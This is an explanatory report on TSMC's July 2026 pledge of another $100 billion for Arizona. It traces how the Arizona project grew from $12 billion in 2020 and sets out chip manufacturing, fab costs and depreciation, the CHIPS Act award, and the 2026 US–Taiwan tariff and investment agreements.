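# TSMC's July 2026 Pledge of Another $100 Billion for Arizona

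## What TSMC makes and how a chip factory is paid for

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. On 16 July 2026 it pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, raising its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion. The Arizona project began in 2020 as a $12 billion plan and has since grown many times over, most recently because of demand for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). How chip factories work and how their owners pay for them determine what such a pledge commits the company to, and when.

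TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It opened in 1987 and, according to its 2025 annual report, has never designed or sold a chip under its own name. This policy is meant to attract chip designers, who must hand their plans to the manufacturer and would hesitate to do so if it sold rival products. Nvidia and AMD design processors for AI and graphics, Apple and Qualcomm design phone chips, and Broadcom designs networking chips and custom AI processors. None of the five owns a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) capable of the most advanced work.

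TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, but its ten largest customers supplied 78% of revenue, according to the risk chapter of the same document. The top two supplied 19% and 17%. Sales to "Customer A" doubled in a year, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion, while sales to "Customer B" rose only from NT$624 billion to NT$645 billion. That pattern fits Nvidia and Apple, though TSMC names neither. Companies headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of revenue.

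### From blank wafer to AI processor

Chips are made on wafers, polished discs of silicon 12 inches across that TSMC buys from outside suppliers. The fab builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto the coating, etch away the film that the pattern leaves uncovered and polish the surface flat. They repeat this cycle dozens of times, and an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab.

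The projection step, lithography, limits how fine the circuits can be. Light carries the pattern from a mask, a plate that holds the design of one layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce and focus it. Each machine costs well over $100 million. A single exposure covers at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, known as the reticle limit, and no individual chip, or die, can be larger.

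When the last layer is finished, test equipment touches fine probes to every die and records which ones work. The share that work is called the yield. A wafer has room for only about 65 dies of the maximum size, so even a few defects are expensive. After testing, a saw cuts the wafer into individual dies.

A defect-free die still needs large memory beside it and a connection to a circuit board before it can work as an AI processor. Nvidia's Blackwell processors combine two large compute dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. Memory manufacturers, not TSMC, make the stacks. Advanced packaging joins these parts into one dense module, and TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The dies and memory stacks go side by side onto an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries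 data between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, which connects the module to power and to the rest of the computer. After a final round of tests, the processor is ready for a server.

These modules are growing. In April 2026 TSMC was producing CoWoS modules 5.5 times the reticle limit, or roughly 47 square centimetres, and it plans a version for 2028 at 14 times the limit, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks (TSMC, 2026). One bad joint can ruin every good part in such a module, so packaging yields matter a great deal. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts them above 98%, which leaves little to gain from fewer failures. Packaging plants, however, are in short supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor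 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

A packaging plant is a different facility from a fab, although TSMC often calls both fabs, and the two can be on different continents. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported in July 2026 that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. Some Nvidia products don't depend on CoWoS. Graphics cards for games generally use ordinary memory chips placed around the processor on the circuit board.

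### What the node names mean

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name is a label for a set of changes that let a designer fit more transistors into the same area, run them faster or run them on less power. No part of the chip has to match the size suggested by the name, such as 3 nanometres for N3 or 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres) for A14.

The largest recent change is in the shape of the transistor, the tiny switch from which all digital circuits are built. In N4 and N3, which use a design called FinFET, the current flows through an upright fin, and the gate that turns it on and off touches the fin on three sides. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives tighter control and wastes less current when the switch is off. The sequence below combines TSMC's account of its technology in the 2025 annual report with the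 schedule Wei gave in July 2026.

| Node | Transistor | Volume production | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | FinFET | 2022 | Enhanced version of N5 |
| N3 | FinFET | 2022 | Full generation after N5 |
| N2 | Nanosheet, first generation | 2025 | Full generation after N3 |
| A14 | Nanosheet, second generation | 2028 (planned) | Full generation after N2 |

Volume production means making chips for sale in quantity, after trial runs. TSMC expects A14 to run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. It also expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry in a given area. The power saving may matter most to owners of large data centres, since electricity limits how many processors a site can run.

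TSMC also sells variants between these steps. A16 builds on N2 and moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. A14 leaves out this feature, which adds cost and has little benefit for many phone and personal computer chips, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* explains. A12, due in 2029, will add it to the A14 generation. These dates can change, and A16 has already slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

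### Why a fab costs so much and takes so long

Most of the money for a chip factory goes on machines. At the end of 2025, TSMC's accounts listed machinery and equipment that had cost NT$6,237 billion (about $195 billion at NT$32 to the dollar) and buildings that had cost NT$1,192 billion. Machinery was therefore about 84% of the two together, even though the buildings figure includes clean rooms and electrical plant. TSMC has accumulated its equipment over decades, however, and buildings take a larger share of the early spending at a new site. In 2025, a year of heavy construction, buildings made up about 35% of what TSMC added to the two categories. A reasonable guess is that equipment accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of a new leading-edge fab.

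Fabs for newer nodes cost more because each wafer goes through more steps, and many of those steps need more precise machines. A fab also needs enough of each machine to keep wafers moving through the whole sequence. As a result, a plant that makes a few tens of thousands of wafers a month costs tens of billions of dollars.

TSMC pays for this mainly with money from the chips it already sells. In the second quarter of 2026 its operations generated NT$783 billion in cash, while its capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on buildings and equipment, was NT$496 billion. It also borrows, with about NT$992 billion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, and receives some government support.

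Time is the other difficulty. Developing a technology and the products that use it, preparing the capacity and ramping up to high volume takes more than five years, Wei said on the July call, and five to seven for A14. The work starts with research, on which TSMC spent NT$246 billion in 2025, separately from its capex. Customers then try out the process on test chips and adapt their designs to it. Meanwhile, TSMC puts up the building, fits out the clean room and orders machines from a few suppliers with long delivery times. It then installs the machines and begins trial production, and engineers work on the yield until TSMC can sell the fab's output in quantity. Wei, borrowing a customer's phrase, said that changing foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", because it means going through much of this again.

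The stages overlap, so TSMC has to commit money before it knows how the technology will turn out. In 2025 it was already starting work on a fab for A14 in Taichung, Taiwan, three years before planned volume production. In July 2026 A14 was still in development, with yields close to 90% on a block of test memory. A fab for an established node skips the research stage but still goes through the others. TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in 2025, and the first machines are due to go in only in September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, with production to follow.

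### Depreciation and the cost of idle machines

When a company buys a machine for cash, it spreads the price over the machine's expected life and records a portion as a cost each year. This yearly cost is called depreciation. TSMC depreciates machinery in equal amounts over five years and buildings over 10 to 20. Depreciation begins when an asset is ready for use, so a half-built fab uses cash but does not yet reduce reported profit. At the end of 2025, TSMC had NT$1,519 billion in unfinished construction and equipment. Depreciation on assets in use was NT$675 billion that year, or about 18% of revenue, and NT$590 billion of it was for machinery.

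Once depreciation begins, it continues even when the machines are idle. The following figures are illustrative and are not TSMC's. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, with $16 billion spent on equipment depreciated over five years and $4 billion on buildings depreciated over ten. Annual depreciation is $3.2 billion on the equipment and $0.4 billion on the buildings, or $3.6 billion in total. The fab can make 30,000 wafers a month, sells each for $25,000 and spends $5,000 per wafer on costs other than depreciation.

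| Illustrative fab | Full use | Half use |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| Depreciation a year | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Depreciation per wafer | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Other costs per wafer | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Price per wafer | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 0% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. In this example, halving the output reduces it to zero, even though the price and technology are unchanged. A real fab would do somewhat worse, because staff and maintenance costs are also partly fixed.

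A fab becomes more profitable after its first five years, once its equipment is written off. In the example, depreciation then falls to $0.4 billion a year, or about $1,100 per wafer at full use, and the gross margin rises to about 76% if the price holds. Prices on older nodes usually fall, so the real gain is smaller. TSMC still benefits on a large scale, because by the end of 2025 it had written off about 77% of what its machinery had cost. A new fab in Arizona has to compete within the company with older plants in Taiwan whose machines are already written off.

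TSMC can reduce idle capacity by moving equipment between related nodes. In 2026, for example, it was converting N5 machines in Taiwan to make N3 chips. But it cannot turn a fab back into cash, and it must choose its size years before the orders arrive.

### Pledge, budget and money spent

News about chip factories mixes pledges, budgets and capex. A pledge is an announced investment total. When an analyst asked in July whether the new $100 billion would be spent over three years or five, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because progress would depend on the market and customer demand. A budget is the range TSMC publishes for one year's capex across all its sites, including those in Taiwan, Japan and Germany. TSMC can revise the range each quarter, and in July it set the 2026 range at $60 billion to $64 billion. Capex is the amount spent, which was $15.7 billion in the second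 quarter of 2026.

The figures overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. A dollar that TSMC spends on an Arizona fab in 2026 counts toward both that year's budget and a pledge. Even specialists blur the terms. On the July call, an analyst from the bank UBS described the whole $265 billion as capex in Arizona, most of which TSMC had yet to spend.

Transfers within the company also cause confusion. At the start of July, Han (2026) reported in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* that Taiwan's Department of Investment Review had approved a $20 billion capital injection from TSMC into its Arizona subsidiary. The approval is firmer than a pledge because it gives the subsidiary access to a definite sum for a fab and a packaging plant, but the money becomes capex only when the subsidiary pays builders and equipment suppliers.

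An underused fab is expensive, so TSMC has good reason to leave a pledge undated. It can build faster while orders are strong and put off buying machines if orders weaken. The machines make up most of a fab's cost and lose their value soonest.

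## Arizona from 2020 to 2025, from $12 billion to $165 billion

TSMC's first Arizona pledge, in May 2020, specified a node, a monthly output, a starting year and a period for the spending. The pledges then grew larger and, on the whole, less specific. By March 2025 the total had reached $165 billion, almost 14 times the original figure, and the newest facilities on the list had no dates.

| Announced | Total pledged | Facilities planned | Promised start of production |
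|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 fab (N5) | 2024 |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 fabs (N4; N3) | 2024; 2026 |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | 3 fabs (N4; N3 and N2; N2 or newer) | First half of 2025; 2028; end of the decade |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 fabs and 2 packaging plants | No dates for the added facilities |

Each total includes the one before it, so the pledge of March 2025 added $100 billion.

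### One fab becomes two

TSMC (2020) announced on 15 May that it intended to build one fab in Arizona for its N5 process, with an output of 20,000 wafers a month and more than 1,600 employees. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024. TSMC expected to spend about $12 billion on the project from 2021 to 2029, including both capital expenditure and other spending, or some $1.3 billion a year.

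The federal government and the state of Arizona had promised support, but TSMC did not say how much. It said "forward-looking investment policies" in the United States would be crucial to the project. TSMC started construction in April 2021 without knowing how much federal money it would get. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022, offering grants, loans and tax credits to companies that build chip factories in the country.

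In December 2022, TSMC (2022) said it had begun building a second fab and put the cost of the two at about $40 billion, more than three times the original figure. The first fab would still start in 2024 but would make N4 chips instead of N5. The second would make N3 chips from 2026. Together they would produce more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month, two and a half times the output first planned. The second fab's newer node probably explains much of why cost rose more than output, though the two cost estimates may not cover quite the same items.

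TSMC made the announcement at a ceremony in Phoenix for the arrival of the first machines. President Joe Biden and the chief executives of Apple, AMD and Nvidia attended. Biden had signed the CHIPS Act a few months earlier, but the Commerce Department had not yet awarded TSMC anything.

### Why both fabs slipped

Seven months after the ceremony, TSMC moved the start of production at the first fab to 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Mark Liu, then its chairman, attributed the delay to a shortage of workers in Arizona who knew how to install equipment in a chip fab. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. The earlier target was late 2024, according to Fortune (2023), so the delay might have been as short as a few months.

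The order of events fits Liu's explanation. The first machines arrived 20 months after construction began, and by July 2023 TSMC was entering the stage of installing the most delicate ones. Relations on the site were also poor. Fortune (2024) described workers' difficulties with safety and management, and TSMC reached an accord with the construction unions only in late 2023.

TSMC also had less reason to hurry than it would have two years later. On the same July call, it forecast that its 2023 revenue would fall around 10% and said it was tightening capital spending where appropriate. AI server processors made up only about 6% of its revenue. Liu did not connect the delay with weak demand, and the shortage of installers may fully explain it. Still, TSMC would probably have tried harder to keep the original date if it had been turning customers away.

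In January 2024 TSMC also delayed the second fab, from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. This time, according to Data Center Knowledge's *TSMC's Second Factory in Arizona Delayed as US Grants Remain in Flux*, the company openly tied its plans for the fab to American incentives, and Liu said that decisions about overseas plants depended on customers' needs and the necessary level of government support. TSMC was still waiting to hear what it would receive, so it had some reason to stress the connection.

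Wei gave a fuller list of obstacles at a university event in Taiwan in January 2025. He said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work then took at least twice as long as in Taiwan (South China Morning Post, 2025). Parts of the process had no local rules, so TSMC paid a team of experts to work with the local government. They established 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million, according to The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). Wei also mentioned gaps in the local supply chain and, again, the lack of skilled workers.

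Companies that build fabs give similar accounts. In Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, an executive of United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese builder that works for TSMC, said his company had underestimated operating costs, the wait for permits and the detail that American blueprints require. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, says the whole process takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. It attributes the difference to permits and to American crews not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits help explain why American fabs take so long, but they explain less of the delay TSMC announced in July 2023, because the first building was by then far enough along for machines to be installed.

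### The CHIPS Act award

On 8 April 2024, the day the Commerce Department made its offer, TSMC (2024) added a third fab and raised its planned capital spending in Arizona to more than $65 billion. The third fab would use N2 or a newer process and start production by the end of the decade. TSMC also added N2 to the plans for the second fab, but set its start for 2028, the later end of the range it had given in January. The first fab was to begin production in the first half of 2025.

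In return, the department proposed a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion. TSMC also planned to claim a tax credit of up to 25% of its qualifying capital spending. The grant received most of the attention, but it equals about a tenth of the $65 billion. The tax credit could be worth much more, about $16 billion if the whole $65 billion qualified, which is unlikely.

These terms were preliminary and bound neither side. They also included $50 million for training workers and a commitment by TSMC to support advanced packaging through U.S. partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC*. TSMC did not yet plan its own packaging plants in the United States. The department expected the country to make roughly 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030 because of investments like this one.

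After examining the project in detail, the Commerce Department made the award final on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The amounts did not change. They are maximums, and TSMC did not receive the money on signing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme within the department, said the grant would be paid toward capital spending as TSMC's Arizona subsidiary completed construction, production and commercial milestones. The loans would cover capital spending the subsidiary had already done. NIST did not publish the milestones or the sum attached to each.

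Under this arrangement TSMC has to build before it is paid, and if it abandoned a fab halfway it should lose the payments for the remaining stages. The first fab was close to opening when the award became final, so some money was due soon. According to the Arizona Technology Council, the government planned to pay $1 billion, about 15% of the maximum, by the end of 2024.

### The first chips and their yields

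The first fab then started earlier than its revised date. Wei said in TSMC's *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that it entered high-volume production of N4 chips in the fourth quarter of 2024, because good results from trial wafers had allowed TSMC to bring the schedule forward. The fab narrowly met the 2024 target from the original pledge, about three and a half years after construction began. TSMC had been making N4 chips in Taiwan since 2022. Wei said a new node always has to start there because the process is so complicated that the first fab must be close to the researchers who developed it.

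TSMC did not say how many wafers the site was making when volume production began. The site's costs began to noticeably reduce the company's gross margin only in the second quarter of 2025, which suggests that output was small at first.

Three public statements about yields differ slightly. In October 2024 Fortune reported that early yields in Arizona had surpassed those in Taiwan. In November the Commerce Department's NIST put them "on par with similar factories in Taiwan", and in January Wei called them comparable. The claim that yields are comparable is safer because it comes from TSMC itself and from a department that had just spent months examining the project, although both had reasons to present the fab as a success. Neither gave a percentage, so outsiders cannot check the comparison or tell which products it covers.

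One would also hope for parity on a node that TSMC had already run elsewhere for two years. Reaching it resolves the doubt about whether an American workforce could make advanced chips as reliably as a Taiwanese one, at least for N4, but production in Arizona still costs more.

### The White House announcement of March 2025

On 3 March, less than two months after that call, Wei stood beside Trump at the White House and pledged another $100 billion. TSMC (2025) dated its announcement 4 March, which was already the date in Taiwan. The money would pay for three more fabs, TSMC's first two packaging plants in the United States and a research centre. TSMC expected the work to support 40,000 construction jobs over the next four years, but gave no completion date or figure for wafer output.

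Wei gave more details in April, in TSMC's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The third and fourth fabs would use N2 and A16, and the fifth and sixth would use newer nodes. When all six were complete, Arizona would have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer nodes. The research centre would employ about 1,000 engineers, a tenth of the company's existing research staff. They would first work on improving production so that the Arizona fabs could operate independently.

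The new pledge came with no new grant. The CHIPS award covers the first three fabs, and TSMC's announcement referred only to "needed government support". In April, Wei said the company had asked officials for help with permits. He wanted either every chipmaker to receive subsidies or none to.

At a Republican dinner in April 2025, Trump attributed the investment to a threat. He said he had given TSMC no money and had only warned the company that it would pay a tax of up to 100% if it did not build in the United States. His claim about money is true of the additional $100 billion but not of the whole project, because the Biden administration had signed an award to TSMC five months earlier.

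TSMC did not cite the tariff threat as a reason for the expansion, which Wei told analysts was "all because of our customers' request". He named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom. He said tariffs were a matter between governments and that TSMC took no part in the talks. When an analyst asked whether investing $165 billion would exempt TSMC's chips from tariffs, he declined to guess. The United States and Taiwan did not reach a trade agreement until 2026.

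Demand does not fully explain the additional $100 billion pledge, at least not its timing, because TSMC's forecasts were the same in April 2025, after the pledge, as they had been in January. The company expected revenue to grow by close to the mid-20s percent in 2025. It expected AI processor revenue to double that year and to grow at an average rate approaching the mid-40s percent a year over the five years from 2024. In April, Wei described the shortage of CoWoS packaging as slightly less severe than before. The 2025 budget also stayed at $38 billion to $42 billion, and only "a small amount" of it related to the new plan.

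By the second call, Trump had taken office and was threatening tariffs on imported chips. TSMC could respond with a large pledge that committed it to fairly little, because the pledge had no schedule. The customers' requests could still have been a real reason to expand, since a fab takes years to build and TSMC may well have expected to need more American capacity whatever happened in Washington. Most plausibly, demand made the expansion worth planning, and the tariff threat influenced when TSMC announced it and how large a number it chose.

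TSMC's public statements are little help in deciding between the two. Liu said in April 2024, while Biden was in office, that the CHIPS Act gave TSMC the opportunity to make its "unprecedented investment". In March 2025, after Trump had returned to office, Wei traced the whole project to Trump's "vision and support" in 2020.

*TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump* (Wu, 2025) reports that in June Wei reaffirmed the pledge of an additional $100 billion, even as he blamed traffic congestion for delays to TSMC's expansion in south-western Japan.

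### Faster again in July 2025

Demand had a clearer effect on the schedule. In April Wei had said that TSMC was trying to bring the second fab forward from 2028 by at least a couple of quarters. On 17 July, in its *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), TSMC changed this to "several quarters". By then its forecasts had changed too. TSMC now expected revenue to grow by around 30% in 2025, and Wei said that N3 capacity would stay very tight for a couple of years.

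The second fab was planned for the N3 node, and its building was already complete, so TSMC could save time by installing machines sooner. TSMC had added N2 to the plan for this fab in April 2024 but no longer mentioned it there. N2 was now to start in Arizona at the third fab, which broke ground in April 2025, according to Axios' *TSMC speeds up chip factory expansion in Phoenix* (2025).

TSMC gave no new date for the second fab, but several quarters before 2028 would mean 2027, or possibly late 2026 on a generous reading. The decision recovered much of the time lost since 2022, but probably not enough to meet the original promise of production in 2026.

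TSMC also wanted to speed up the third fab, but Wei had warned in April that a labour shortage in Arizona and the need for permits limited how fast it could go. Much the same problems had delayed the first fab. TSMC set no dates for the next three fabs and said construction would depend on customers' needs.

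## January to June 2026, the trade agreement and the expected pledge

Newspapers had been reporting a figure of roughly $100 billion for six months before TSMC pledged that additional amount on 16 July 2026. By then, TSMC had bought more land in Phoenix, and the United States and Taiwan had signed a deal that rewarded Taiwanese chipmakers for building in America. Wei had also told shareholders that TSMC was discussing a larger plan with the government.

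### A second plot in north Phoenix

On 7 January TSMC bought 902 acres of state land immediately south of its Phoenix site for $197.25 million. It was the only bidder and paid the appraised value. *Sold to the Only Bidder* (Gass, 2026) says the auction took less than five minutes. TSMC had bought its first plot, of 1,129 acres, in the same way in December 2020 for $89 million. The price per acre nearly tripled, from about $79,000 to about $219,000.

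The buyer also had to take on about $250 million of work on roads, water and waste, more than the land cost. The land and the work together come to less than half a percent of $100 billion, so the purchase gave TSMC room to expand while committing it to very little.

TSMC first wanted the north Phoenix land for buildings it had already promised. It declared its interest in September 2025, when a spokesperson said the company needed more room for its planned expansion, according to AZ Central's *TSMC pays $197M for north Phoenix land to propel expansion* (2026). At that time, TSMC planned to invest $165 billion. In December, the Phoenix City Council approved rezoning for the facilities TSMC had added to the plan in March 2025.

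Eight days after the auction, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the second plot would support the current plan and give the company more flexibility to respond to demand for AI chips. When an analyst asked about further expansion in the United States, Wei offered the purchase as "a hint" and said TSMC planned many fabs there. He also gave a firmer date for the second fab, the second half of 2027, and said TSMC was applying for permits to build the fourth fab and the first packaging plant.

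### What the two sides signed

The United States and Taiwan signed an investment memorandum on 15 January, the day of that call. They have no formal diplomatic relations, so the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office signed for them. On 12 February they signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which sets out the tariff terms.

The United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. According to the U.S. Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, importers pay either the ordinary duty or 15%, whichever is higher. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. It also planned to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft, and power and other equipment from 2025 through 2029.

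The January memorandum sets out the investment terms, which the two governments described differently. In the table below, the American account comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The Taiwanese account comes from the Cabinet, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026), and from remarks by Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the talks, in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

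| Term | American account | Taiwanese account |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investment by Taiwanese companies | At least $250 billion, all new | $250 billion, with no deadline |
| Credit guarantees from Taiwan | At least $250 billion | Up to $250 billion |
| Duty-free chip imports | 2.5 or 1.5 times new US capacity | Final rates and quotas not yet settled |

Taiwan's credit guarantees are promises to back loans to companies that invest in the United States. The $250 billion figure is a minimum if the wording is "at least" and a maximum if it is "up to." BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* treats the wording as one of several unsettled points that put the deal at risk.

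TSMC did not sign the memorandum, and Cheng said that companies would decide when to invest. USTR says the memorandum "contemplates" that Taiwanese companies will increase their investments, which is milder than the Commerce Department's wording. The deal therefore worked mainly as an incentive for TSMC.

### How the chip quota works

The incentive is relief from tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to tax imports on grounds of national security. A Taiwanese company that builds chip capacity in the United States may bring in a certain quantity of chips without paying these duties. The Commerce Department gives two formulas:

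- During the approved construction period, the quota is 2.5 times the planned new US capacity.
- After completion, it is 1.5 times the new US capacity.

Suppose TSMC builds a fab with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. The department did not say how it would measure capacity, so this example assumes it would count wafers.

| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
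| Duty-free imports | 75,000 | 45,000 |
| Output of the new US fab | 0 | 30,000 |
| Total supply free of chip duties | 75,000 | 75,000 |

When the fab is finished, the import quota falls by 40%, from 2.5 times the fab's capacity to 1.5 times. The fab's own output makes up the difference if it runs at full capacity and sells everything in the United States.

Now suppose American customers come to need 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC would have to either pay duty on 25,000 of them or start building another 10,000 wafers a month of US capacity, which would raise its quota by 25,000. A company therefore benefits from continuing to expand. A pledge alone would probably not raise the quota, since the larger quota applies during an "approved construction period".

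Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional $100 billion investment into Arizona fabs* reports that analysts cited by the Financial Times thought TSMC might not have enough US capacity after 2032 to keep all its American shipments exempt, and might need more fabs by around 2035. They attributed the problem to the end of the larger construction quota. As the example shows, the end of that quota would cause a shortage only if American demand also grew or the new fabs ran below capacity.

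The value of the quota also depends on the duty charged on imports above it. The Commerce Department promised a "lower preferential" rate without giving a figure, and Taiwan was asking for 15%.

### What remained of the tariffs by July

Later in February the US Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs, which Trump had imposed under a law on economic emergencies. The 15% rate for Taiwan included one of these tariffs, so the ruling removed the legal basis for much of what the two sides had negotiated. The Taipei Times (2026) reported on 24 February that Taiwan's legislature had not yet ratified the trade agreement, which cannot take effect without the legislature's approval. In early March Premier Cho Jung-tai was still waiting for Washington to clarify the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026).

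The chip terms had a stronger legal basis because Section 232 is a separate law, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer points out. Trump had used it in January to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips. Products that help develop the American technology supply chain are exempt, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. The news aggregator Particle News lists US data centres among the exempt uses, which would spare many of the AI processors TSMC makes.

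The larger risk for TSMC was a second phase, in which Trump could impose "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips and offer relief to companies that invest in the United States. The Commerce Department had to report on trade negotiations by 14 April and on the market for data centre chips by 1 July. On 28 May Cheng said that Washington had no timetable for Section 232 chip tariffs and that the preferential treatment agreed in January still applied, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan gets preferential treatment for chip exports to US under MOU* (2026).

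Around the same time, the United States carried out another part of the January deal by capping Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and timber at 15%, according to the Taiwanese-American advocacy group FAPA (2026). By early summer, the memorandum was therefore at least partly in effect, while the trade agreement had lost much of its legal basis.

Seven weeks before the July pledge, the quota mostly protected TSMC from a tariff that did not yet exist. A wider tariff would also be hard to collect. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's 2025 exports to the United States at $198 billion, of which only $8.2 billion were chips sold on their own. Most of Taiwan's other chips arrive inside servers, phones and other products, and importers may not know what each chip is worth. A threatened tariff can still influence a company planning fabs for the 2030s, but TSMC was under less immediate pressure than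 it had been in January.

### Whether TSMC's money counts toward the $250 billion

TSMC pledged $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. In Reuters' *Taiwan aims to be strategic AI partner with US under tariff deal*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Taiwan's $250 billion commitment included the first pledge and that more would follow. Including the 2025 pledge is hard to reconcile with his department's fact sheet, which calls the investments new.

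The July pledge very probably counts toward the $250 billion too, though the official summaries don't list which investments qualify. The best evidence is that the other investments, including TSMC's existing $100 billion, total only about $150 billion, and few Taiwanese companies other than TSMC could provide the remaining $100 billion or so. According to Financial Times figures relayed by Tom's Hardware in February, TSMC's suppliers account for about $30 billion of that total, and Foxconn and other companies that assemble AI servers account for no more than $20 billion. If both pledges count, TSMC will provide $200 billion of the $250 billion, or 80%.

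Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026) attributed the whole $250 billion to TSMC, with $165 billion announced and $85 billion still to come. Both governments describe the sum as a commitment by Taiwanese companies in general, so this is probably a mistake. On the day of the July pledge, Fortune (2026) said only that Taiwan's promise included spending by TSMC.

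### Reports and rumours of more fabs

The press reported the main elements of the pledge before the two governments signed anything. On 13 January, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 5 More Fabs in Arizona Under U.S. Trade Deal* (2026) summarised the coverage. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal expected TSMC to commit to at least five more fabs as part of the trade deal. Bloomberg expected at least four, at more than $20 billion each, and said the added investment could approach or exceed $100 billion. Its source said those four would open in the 2030s.

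In February, a market rumour held that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in four fabs, bringing the total to $265 billion, which exactly matched the eventual pledge. Tom's Hardware reported the rumour cautiously. It may have come from someone who knew TSMC's plans, but anyone who had read Bloomberg's report could have reached the same total by adding $100 billion to the $165 billion already pledged.

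Later rumours predicted a larger expansion. In early March the expected total was ten fabs, the six already planned plus four more. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, then reported 12 fabs and four packaging plants, although Tom's Hardware warned that some of the numbers didn't add up. The July pledge brought the planned total to 12 facilities, including packaging plants, so the newspaper's source may have confused facilities with fabs. TSMC confirmed none of these figures before July.

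### The shareholders' meeting and Taiwan's approval

Wei came closest to confirming a new pledge at TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting on 4 June. Asked when the company would announce more investment in the United States, he said it had plans and was discussing them with the government, but would never announce them without the Taiwanese government's approval. *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that he said Taiwan would remain TSMC's largest production base. Wei said the two plots in Phoenix would be enough for the next ten years, so a larger pledge would not require another land purchase soon.

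Taiwan's Department of Investment Review, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, examines companies' applications to make investments of this kind in foreign businesses. The same procedure applies to other companies and industries. At its meeting on 2 July, the department also cleared an insurer's investment in Jersey property leasing and a $49 million expansion in Thailand. Taiwan separately restricts which chip technologies TSMC may take abroad.

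At the same meeting the department approved the $20 billion capital injection into TSMC's Arizona subsidiary. It was the sixth approval for TSMC's American operations and raised the total to $44 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026).

That decision came two weeks before the pledge and did not cover the additional $100 billion. The $44 billion approved so far is about a sixth of the $265 billion that TSMC now plans to invest. The subsidiary can also pay for construction with loans, American subsidies and its own earnings, so it can spend more than the approved total. But TSMC will probably still need several more approvals to complete the plan, and Taiwan's government could object or ask for changes each time.

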